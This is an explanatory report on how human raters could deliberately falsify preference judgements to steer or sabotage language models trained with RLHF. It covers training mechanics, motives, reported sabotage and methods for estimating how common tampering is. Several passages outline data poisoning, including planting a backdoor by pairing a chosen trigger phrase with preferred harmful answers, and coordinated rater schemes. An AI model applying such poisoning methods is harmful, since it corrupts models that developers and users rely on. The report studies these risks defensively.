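# Deliberate tampering by human raters in AI training

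## How do raters shape a model, and what counts as tampering?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous quantity of writing. It can then continue a passage convincingly but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Later training turns it into an assistant, partly using human judgements. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. A rater is anyone who supplies such judgements, whether a paid contractor, a volunteer or a user who clicks a thumbs-up button.

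The method assumes that raters choose the answer they think is better. A rater who knows that these choices train the model, and who wants it to turn out differently or badly, can tamper with it by choosing the worse answer on purpose. In the data, tampering looks the same as several more innocent behaviors.

### From a click to a changed model

The standard method for training a model on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to predict that feedback, and using the reward model to train the language model. Developers usually repeat these steps several times.

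A user, a rater or the developer writes a prompt. The language model produces two answers to it, and a rater compares them. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers commonly record only which answer the rater preferred and discard how strong the preference was. The preferred answer need not be good, or even correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other one.

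The developer then trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, since adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. With a gap of 0, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, A wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises this to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

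Suppose 100 raters judge a single pair and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or almost exactly 1. If ten of those 73 switch to B, the split becomes 63 to 37 and the gap falls to 0.53, so changing a tenth of the votes removes nearly half of the gap. During training, an unexpected vote also has more effect than an expected one, whatever the reason for it. When the reward model already predicts A at 73%, a vote for B pushes the gap down with a strength of 0.73, while a vote for A pushes it up with a strength of only 0.27.

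Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair. More often, only one or a few raters judge each pair, and the reward model has to generalise from many different pairs. Honest votes on similar answers therefore dilute a dishonest rater's false vote, but that vote also affects the scores of answers that no human has read.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard to score well tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates. People mostly influence this step indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

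Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before the training. Neither method has a term for why a rater chose one answer over another.

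### Who does the rating in 2026

Contractors do much of the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, then rate and critique the replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. A follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), cites an internal document stating that OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

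These contractors are often specialists. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 of them more than $4 million a day in total, or roughly $130 each. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates who grade models' answers. Instead of comparing answers, some professionals now write detailed criteria for what a good financial analysis or piece of advertising copy must contain, and developers use the criteria as a test. A false criterion could do more harm than a false comparison, because it would affect every answer the developer tests with it.

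The other human raters are ordinary users. Chat applications sometimes show them two replies and ask which is better, and many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert points out that, depending on the application, those clicks may train a later model or only help the company compare existing ones.

AI systems also act as judges, though Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. Teams new to the method often use an AI judge for comparisons instead of human raters, because good human data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. In mathematics and programming, developers often need neither kind of judge, since a program can check whether the answer is right or the code runs. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, and false ratings are also hardest to detect there.

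### What makes a judgement tampering

Tampering means deliberately giving judgements that the rater does not hold, or that break the instructions, to change the trained model. The rater must know what the judgements are for, have a motive to distort them, and have an opportunity to do so with some effect.

Raters vary in how much they know about the work they are doing. A New Zealand rater, writing in The Spinoff, described answering a recruitment message that openly sought postgraduates to train leading-edge AI models, then reading long documents on how to score replies for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety. Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor contractor, knew less. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that her managers referred only to "the client" and that nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. She did know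 that she was training an AI system, which is enough for crude sabotage, but she would have needed to know more to steer a particular company's model towards a particular opinion.

Tampering must be motivated by a wish to alter the model, but that wish need not be malicious. Someone who marks down accurate answers about a political party, hoping the assistant will stop giving them, is tampering even if they believe the public will benefit. Resentment alone does not qualify. Katie Williams, a video editor who rates clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Futurism relayed. The joke is evidence that she understood the purpose of the work, but not that she rated any clips falsely.

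A rater's opportunity to tamper depends on how the developer runs the project. A rater who works alone and also writes the prompts has much more opportunity than one whose every judgement goes to a second reader. Even without tampering, data buyers discard some work for poor quality, and Lambert says that teams expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

This example illustrates how tampering differs from behaviour that resembles it. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A says in two sentences that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and that the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. Answer B gives five accurate paragraphs on how both drugs work, with the same warning in the fourth. Raters are instructed to choose the more helpful answer. Most choose A, and one chooses B.

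That rater may have made a mistake, such as skimming A and thinking it said the combination was safe. People are worse at monitoring their own choices than one might expect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare pieces of text and then secretly swapped their stated preferences. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. A tired rater on the two-hundredth pair of the day may also click whichever answer is on the right. Or the rater may have had no real view and clicked only because the form required it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common, particularly for questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, a shift that did not require deliberate tampering.

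Shortcuts are closer to tampering because they are deliberate. For example, a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice is knowingly breaking the instructions and presenting that choice as their own. Contractors have lost their jobs over this. One told Cox that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught", and Mercor says that its contracts forbid the practice. But the rater wants to finish sooner and doesn't care how the model changes. Casper and colleagues trace the temptation to payment per item, which rewards speed.

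Raters may also disagree honestly. A rater may sincerely prefer B, believing that patients who understand the danger are more likely to heed the warning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detailed answer suits one user but seems too long to another, and treats it separately from labelling mistakes. The rater who prefers B is in a minority but has done the job properly, and a developer who treats that dissent as hostility is mistaken. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a training method that can reverse the votes of raters who persistently oppose the rest, and warns that where values legitimately differ, the reversal could override valid preferences.

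The tamperer thinks A is better but clicks B, because they want an assistant that buries its warnings, or just a worse assistant. The dataset records the same preference for B over A from all of these raters. It doesn't record their beliefs or goals, which are what distinguish them.

Random clicking is tampering if the rater hopes to spoil the model, but only carelessness if the rater is bored. A contractor who told Cox they wanted to sabotage training described both random choices and deliberately bad ones. Exaggeration can also be tampering, because a rater who finds response A slightly better but marks it "much better" to outweigh colleagues is reporting a judgement they do not hold.

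Someone else can also steer a model through honest raters. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied a coordinator who decides which rater sees which item, using past judgements to guess how each will respond. Every rater answers truthfully and handles as many items as before. They simulated this with recorded judgements of chatbot safety from 104 people, taking three judgements from each. In one split of the data, assignments designed to raise the number of "unsafe" judgements produced a model that flagged 72% of new items as unsafe, against 16% under assignments that ignored past judgements. In another split the rise was only from 0 to 5%, so the size of the effect varied widely. This manipulates the training, but it isn't tampering by raters, and checking the raters' honesty would not reveal it.

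In this report, a group of raters is contaminated if it includes people whose knowledge of the task and whose motives lead them to tamper, much as a jury can be contaminated. AI researchers more often use "contamination" to mean that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Anthropic uses it this way when it notes that unpublished test material lets it measure a skill "without contamination from training data".

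By 2023, Casper and colleagues had warned about malicious raters under the heading "Individual human evaluators can poison data", separately from their discussion of mistakes and cut corners. They were concerned that a project with many raters may well include a compromised one, and that raters can have considerable freedom in what they write. An earlier Anthropic project had let raters talk with the model about any subject. A malicious rater in that position could keep inserting a chosen phrase and prefer the harmful answer whenever the phrase appeared. The finished model might then behave well until somebody typed the phrase, a hidden fault known as a backdoor.

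The survey classed the problem as "tractable", meaning that better practice within RLHF could deal with it, but also said it was "unclear how feasible these attacks are". Its evidence came from related methods. Other researchers had planted such faults with very few examples in instruction tuning, where a model learns from example answers rather than from comparisons. Those results may not carry over to RLHF. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that an attacker who can change only which answer wins has a less direct and less predictable effect on the finished model than one who can change numerical rewards.

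## Does knowing the purpose of the task change how people rate?

Tampering requires knowing what the ratings are for, but that knowledge might also change the choices of a rater who doesn't want to interfere. Psychologists have studied this possibility for more than sixty years, because participants in experiments often guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

### Helping and spoiling

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a study's hypothesis to its participants. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. If a researcher gives the same test twice with a treatment in between, participants can see that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought most volunteers want to be a "good subject" whose behaviour confirms the hypothesis,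 and act on this wish largely without realising it.

Some of the evidence was informal. Orne's team gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and took away their watches. The volunteers were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, volunteers had to tear up each finished sheet, and they still carried on for hours. They said afterwards that they had taken it for something like an endurance test. In a more careful experiment, two groups spent four hours in the same comfortable room. One group had a red panic button and other trappings of a sensory deprivation study, while the ten people in the second group were told they were only controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, though only six of the differences were significant, at a lenient 10% level.

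Knowing what a researcher wants can also lead people to act against it. Orne noticed that participants may do this in an effort to be honest when the researcher's wishes are too obvious. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, discuss earlier work on "negativistic subjects", who deliberately act against what they take to be the researcher's intentions.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, fit both reactions into one formula. A person choosing an action a, such as how much money to give away, gets the utility

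U(a) = v(a) + a × φ × E[h]

Here v(a) is the value of the action to the person for its own sake. The researcher's wish, h, is +1 for a high action and −1 for a low one, and E[h] is the person's estimate of it, which is 0 for someone with no idea. The desire to please the researcher, φ, is positive for a helper and negative for a "defier". As a simple case, suppose v falls by half the square of the distance from the person's natural choice, a₀. The best action is then a₀ + φE[h], so knowing what the researcher wants only amplifies a desire to please or defy that the person already has. Someone with φ = 0 chooses a₀ however much they know, and a defier who can't tell what the researcher wants also chooses a₀.

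### How large is the effect?

De Quidt and colleagues tested how much people change their behavior when they know what researchers expect. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and eleven standard tasks, including sharing money with a stranger, investing, and pressing keys for pay. Some participants read that the researchers expected people to do more than they normally would, and others that the researchers expected less. The two groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A stronger wording, "You will do us a favor if you" do more (or less), widened the average gap to 0.6 standard deviations. In the sharing task, people encouraged to give less gave 17% less than those encouraged to give more under the mild wording, and 42% less under the strong one.

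Both wordings shifted participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted by similar amounts. This suggests that the request caused most of the effect, although the belief question had only two possible answers, so it could not measure how certain participants were.

In another experiment, people did a task once normally and once after a request for a favour. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. Some of that 5% may have changed their choices for reasons unrelated to the request.

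Mummolo and Peterson found even less. They repeated five political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 people, and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, participants chose between news items from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make participants' answers more likely to support it. The researchers also offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. This sometimes shifted the results, but there was no detectable difference across all the experiments combined.

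One possible reason is that participants weren't paying attention. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), raises this objection and attributes it to Sood, who had studied the quality of online survey answers. Mummolo and Peterson's figures give it some support. About a third of participants who weren't told the purpose could still pick it from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, telling participants the purpose raised the share of correct answers by only 14 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that many had missed or forgotten what they had read minutes earlier.

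In most later experiments, the effect was small. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study but not how they behaved. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* tests whether an ill-intentioned researcher could fake a result by pressing two groups in opposite directions. The pressure did not erase or reverse any real difference, though in larger online samples it could make a difference appear where none existed. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

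Going by this, ordinary raters probably won't change their choices much when they learn that those choices train a model, but it is weaker evidence about tampering. The participants mostly had no stake in what the researchers would conclude, and the 2018 paper expressly sets aside people who misreport for their own ends, such as survey respondents who misstate their income to qualify for a benefit. An average is also a poor way to detect a small minority, since it would barely move if two raters in a hundred reversed every choice.

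The survey participants also had a harder task than a hostile rater has. Each saw only one version of the materials and had to work out which response would support a comparison between groups. A rater sees both answers, has instructions describing what makes one better, and only needs to click the worse one.

### Beliefs about the system

What raters believe about the AI system can affect their ratings, as can the purpose of the task. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference should depend on how well they think the car will drive after training.

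In a simplified version, the safe choice is worth 0, and the risky choice leads to a second decision worth +10 if the system gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If the system gets the second decision right with probability q, the risky choice is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, on average. This is better than the safe choice only when q is above one half. Two honest raters who want the same thing can therefore give opposite judgements if one estimates q at 0.4 and the other at 0.6.

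The team tested whether beliefs change preferences by recruiting 259 people to compare videos of a simulated car. A third of them first saw it drive well, a third saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, each with one clip of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would show the more cautious preference about 66 times in 100 when paired with someone from the good-driving group.

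Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The result is modest evidence for a plausible effect. It also doesn't show whether raters choose differently when they learn that their choices train a system, because all three groups learned this from the instructions.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, because better-informed preferences can train a better system. In their simulations of a robot crossing a grid with cliffs, training generally worked best when the simulated rater's beliefs about the robot's clumsiness were close to the truth. Withholding such information to hinder hostile raters could therefore make honest raters' feedback less useful.

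How a developer asks for a preference can matter too. Wu had each of 50 participants judge 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu secretly swapped the answers immediately after the choice, so that the next page showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's own choice. Wu then asked for a justification. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

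Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since nine of the 39 described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Orne's good subject might well keep quiet too. Wu argues that whether raters noticed makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same uncorrected data either way.

The experiment measured whether people noticed a swap, but did not track whether their preferences changed afterwards. Wu bases the claim that swaps can change preferences on earlier studies, in which people later favoured faces they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. If the same happens to raters, a misleading page could alter their later judgements without their knowledge. Honest people in the experiment also wrote explanations for choices they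 had not made, which is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a sincere choice.

### The dilemma of detailed instructions

Raters need instructions. In the warfarin example, honest raters told only to "choose the more helpful answer" must decide how much background a patient wants. A rule that urgent warnings must come first would settle most of their disagreements, but a hostile rater would also learn from it what the developer is trying to teach and which choice would work against that.

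Vague instructions would reveal less to raters, but they would hinder only targeted tampering, since most people can recognise a dangerous or useless answer without a manual. Honest raters would also disagree more often, which would make false ratings harder to detect. A developer could give each rater only one criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that none sees the whole plan. But then no rater would weigh the criteria against each other, which is often the judgement the developer needs.

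Other information is easier to withhold. A developer can remove the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers, so that a rater who wants to harm one company's model can't simply vote against it. This works less well if the models have recognisable styles. The developer can also hide which answer it favours on a particular item, unless the instructions make it obvious.

Gold questions, which are test items with known answers, can be mixed in unmarked, but they must look like the other questions. In the driving study, every real pair showed legal driving, while the attention checks showed a car hitting a guardrail or running a red light. Those clips were good at catching people who weren't watching, but an attentive saboteur could have spotted them and answered them correctly.

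### The case for blind judging

A blind judge does not know who produced the work or which verdict the organiser expects. Blinding is useful even when nobody is tampering, because honest judges tend to look for support for an answer they already believe. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For every question, the participants gave a first estimate, saw the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

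Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less than when the answer was right. About 74% of their final answers were correct, compared with 75% for the model alone. One participant wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The model also suggested research questions to half of the group, but this did not improve their accuracy.

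The same team had more success when they showed people arguments for both possible answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer preprint, reports that this improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. In that experiment, however, people with the model's help still did no better overall than the model alone.

Neither experiment included a blind group, so they show the bias that blinding is meant to prevent, but not that blinding prevents it. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may guess what a model would say even if nobody tells them. For ordinary comparisons, hiding the model's identity and the developer's expected verdict takes little effort and is probably worth doing. It limits favouritism and deference, but a rater who can see which answer is better can still choose the worse one.

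### Can raters still be kept ignorant?

Orne thought it "inconceivable" that people who know an experiment has a purpose would not guess what it is, even with little evidence. A person who spends the day comparing chatbot answers has plenty of evidence. Recruiters advertise the work as AI training and news outlets describe how it is done, so a developer should assume that paid raters understand the general purpose. Users who occasionally click a thumbs-up button may know less.

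Specific facts are easier to protect, such as the client's name, the version under test and the behaviour the developer hopes to change. Katya, the Mercor contractor, did not know most of them. But secrets are hard to keep in a workforce of thousands. Since the Project Lily leak, any rater who reads the news can learn one of that project's aims. Courts have a similar problem with jurors who have read about a case before the trial.

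Asking raters what they know about a task's purpose may not help much. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide what they have guessed because knowing too much would disqualify them, and experimenters avoid pressing them because they don't want to lose the data. Paid raters who could lose work have at least as strong a reason to seem naive. Orne's remedy was to start by asking an open question about what the experiment was for and to refuse "I don't know" as an answer. When asked this way, the overwhelming majority of students had definite theories.

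## Why would a rater tamper, and has it happened?

A rater who knows what the ratings are for might falsify them to move the model towards their own views, to make it worse, to amuse themselves, or because someone pays or tells them to. The motive affects which ratings they falsify and what might stop them.

### What the rater wants

Someone who wants to move the model towards their own views cares how it turns out. For example, a rater who thinks chatbots are too hostile to herbal medicine might falsify comparisons on that subject but rate answers about cooking and programming honestly, because they want an assistant that is good at everything else. Gold questions on ordinary subjects would not catch this rater. Rules under which a false vote can't bring the model closer to what the rater wants might work better, because the rater would have no reason to cast one. Some raters might also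 be satisfied with a way to object openly to the instructions.

Users can have this motive too. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users, and thousands of people protested within hours. A user who marks down answers they think are good, hoping to force the company to bring GPT-4o back, is tampering, while one who clicks thumbs-down because they miss the old model's manner is giving honest feedback. We don't know whether any protesters tampered.

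A saboteur wants the model to be worse and may not care which answers deteriorate. Rules that make it safe for raters to report their true preferences are little help against a saboteur, who truly prefers bad answers. The developer has to keep saboteurs out, catch them or limit the weight of their votes. The motive still matters, since better treatment might win over someone angry about pay, but probably not someone who believes AI threatens humanity.

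A rater who works for an outside party, such as a rival company or a government, takes on that party's aims. The main difference is that the outside party could recruit several raters and give them the same topic or trigger phrase, so that their false judgements support one another. The backdoor that Casper and colleagues warned about would suit such a scheme. Because these raters want money, the risk of losing well-paid work may deter them more than it would deter a committed opponent of AI. There seems to be no public report of anyone bribing a rater.

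Amusement is probably a more common motive among users than among contractors, because a user loses nothing by clicking the wrong button. The prank isn't very rewarding, though, because any effect would appear much later, perhaps in a different model, and the user would have no way of recognising it.

### One contractor's account

The clearest case is a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and told Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, about sabotaging AI training. They sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, and at other times chose at random without paying attention. They had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work. They doubted that their choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, but told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

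If the account is true, at least one paid rater has had the knowledge, motive and opportunity to tamper, and has done so more than once. It is almost no evidence of how common tampering is, because the contractor is one person who spoke to a reporter, and Cox had publicly invited people who do this work to get in touch. Any other saboteurs who want to keep their jobs have good reason to stay silent, so the lack of similar accounts is not strong evidence that tampering is rare.

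The account would also be hard to verify, since even a complete record of the contractor's ratings would not show the reasons for them. The contractor may have exaggerated, perhaps because sabotage sounds more principled than not paying attention. It is unclear how often they clicked at random and how often they deliberately picked the worse answer. The difference matters because random clicks still pick the better of two answers half the time, while a rater trying to pick the worse one picks the better one only by mistake.

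The contractor was also only guessing about the effect. Researchers have measured how false labels affect a model, and their results are better evidence than one rater's impression.

Most of Cox's article is about the contractors who lost their jobs for using AI, which was a shortcut rather than tampering. One of them said, "I just needed a little boost", and that the job brought no joy or sense of contributing to society, so that person may have been as disaffected as the saboteur.

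Another reason the dismissals can't be used to count saboteurs is that reviewers could miss a careful one. Contractors who review their colleagues' work look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and tasks finished suspiciously fast. They might catch someone who clicks quickly at random, but a rater who reads both answers, waits a normal time and chooses the worse one would show none of these signs.

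### Political instructions

Pressure can also come from the company that commissions the ratings. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises a September 2025 Politico investigation into about 200 people in Barcelona who worked for Transperfect, a translation and data company, evaluating and labelling material for Apple's AI models. Politico compared the guidelines they had used since 2024 with a version Apple issued in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The new version no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added subjects including diversity policies, vaccines, elections and Gaza to a list of sensitive topics, and gave more detail on handling questions about Trump.

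Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false", but did not deny the specific changes. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also denied the report and said the company had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year, none of which changed policy.

Raters who follow such instructions are not tampering, even if the instructions are politically slanted, because they are giving the judgements that the developer asked for. But a change like this could give a rater a motive to tamper. A rater who thinks the new rules are wrong might secretly go on applying the old ones to keep the model as it was, and that would be tampering. There is no evidence that anyone in Barcelona did so. It would be difficult to recognise, because a rater who had missed the latest of the 70 updates a year would give the same answers.

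Luciana (2026), in *This is Capitalism*, gives a first-hand account of resistance among people who do similar work. Luciana labels language data in Spain for an outsourcing firm with Apple projects, and also interviewed colleagues. Their complaints include monotony, impossible productivity targets and unequal pay for different languages. The workers responded with refusal, individual protest, lawsuits, collective action and union organising. Luciana does not list sabotage, but workers trying to win public support and legal cases would be unwise to admit to it. Angry workers do have other ways to act, as these responses show.

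### Grievances among raters

Similar complaints are common in the United States. The technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

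Many also disliked what they thought they were helping to build. Of those surveyed, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% to replace themselves. About three-quarters worried that AI would spread disinformation, and 47% that people would use it to suppress free speech. The survey came from organisations that campaign for better working conditions, so the respondents may be unhappier than data workers in general. Even so, many people in this workforce plausibly have a motive for tampering.

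The same survey suggests more innocent explanations for bad ratings. Among respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. An unhappy rater in these conditions could make many mistakes unintentionally.

Some of these workers may also be unable to alter a model. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Google statement that describes raters' scores as one of many sets of combined data that help the company measure how well its systems work. If the scores are used only for this purpose, false ones could mislead Google about a product's quality, but they would not train the product.

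Katya, a pseudonymous Mercor contractor, had good reason to be resentful. According to 凤凰网, AI had taken over much of the content marketing work she had trained for, and she blamed ChatGPT for losing her job. Mercor then invited her to help train a model to do the same kind of work. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and managers soon cancelled it. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat. When Mercor offered another project, she joined an introductory call on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. But she found working with the model interesting, thought the pay was good and said it felt like having a real job. The article describes no sabotage by her.

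Journalists are in a similar position. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters who judge whether chatbot answers are accurate, clear and natural. One who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and humans to its fuel. Like Katya, these journalists understand what their work is for. A developer that treated that as a sign of hostility would exclude some of its best-qualified raters.

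A tool released in China goes a step further, though it was not made for raters. Caixin Global (2026) reports that "anti-distillation.skill" appeared as companies pushed to capture employees' knowledge for AI systems. It rewrites the documents that employees must hand over, replacing the valuable insights with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee privately keeps the real version. The tool attracted more than four million views, but many viewers may have enjoyed it as a joke and never used it. It is still the closest parallel to a disgruntled rater, because it helps workers give an employer deliberately poor training material that looks satisfactory.

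### People who want to damage models

Some people have openly said they want to damage AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that began in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to add hidden links to code full of logic errors and other bugs. They hope that AI companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training, will gather this code. They write that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people involved work for major US AI companies.

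By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* had described a growing online movement with the same aim. These people are saboteurs in the sense used above, because they want worse models. A promise of better rules would probably not satisfy them, since the Poison Fountain member argued that regulation could no longer stop the technology.

Neither article describes sabotage through ratings. A committed saboteur might reasonably prefer to publish bad code on a website, because that doesn't require getting a job, whereas Katya had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. However, a contractor who comes to share the movement's views after being hired has already passed those checks, and only needs to start choosing the worse answer.

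### How could anyone measure it?

There appears to be no published estimate of how many raters tamper. Asking raters may not produce a reliable one, because those who tamper may lie to protect their income. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed people who do small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 79.6% said they would give an untruthful answer if they felt that a question violated their privacy.

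A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking any of them to admit it individually. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 raters into two groups of 1,000. Raters in one group read three harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and report only how many are true of them. Raters in the other group read the same three and a fourth: "In the past year I deliberately chose an answer I thought was worse, to change the model." If the average count is 1.50 in the first group and 1.53 in the second, the difference is 0.03, so the researcher estimates that the fourth statement is true of 3% of raters. Raters don't say which statements are true, but anyone who reports four has revealed that the fourth is, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

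The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take nearly 100,000 raters, over three times as many as Mercor pays.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a more efficient version to study shortcuts. They surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. About 500 were asked directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The others each saw two lists, one of which included the statement about using AI. Their answers gave an estimate of 14.2%, not significantly different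 from 11.3%. The list estimate had a 95% interval of 9.7% to 18.7%, wider than the direct question's 8.7% to 14.3%, even though four times as many people contributed to it.

The AI statement did not specify whether the study had allowed AI, so the result covers permitted help as well as cheating. A survey about tampering could have a similar fault. The statement "I have given a rating I did not believe" would also count people who were tired or had no opinion, so it would have to include the wish to change the model.

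For rare behaviour, a direct question can be better than a list experiment even if some people lie. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) analysed 30 years of list experiments and found that the error from people hiding the truth was often below 10 percentage points. With tampering it might be much smaller. If 3% of raters tamper and half of them deny it, a direct question underestimates the rate by only 1.5 points, far less than the 7-point margin in the example. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes a way to use both methods together.

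Randomised response lets raters answer a question about tampering without revealing whether they did it. Each rater flips a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands tails, and answers honestly if it lands heads, so a "yes" doesn't show that the rater tampered. Tails should produce about 50% "yes" answers. If 52% of all raters say "yes", the other 2 points come from the half who answered honestly, and 2 points out of 50 gives an estimate that 4% of raters have tampered.

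For randomised response to work, people have to trust the procedure and follow it, and often they don't. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested it on 6,505 Mechanical Turk workers who played dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating. Two common versions, including one that tells some people which answer to give, produced no fewer false reports than a direct question.

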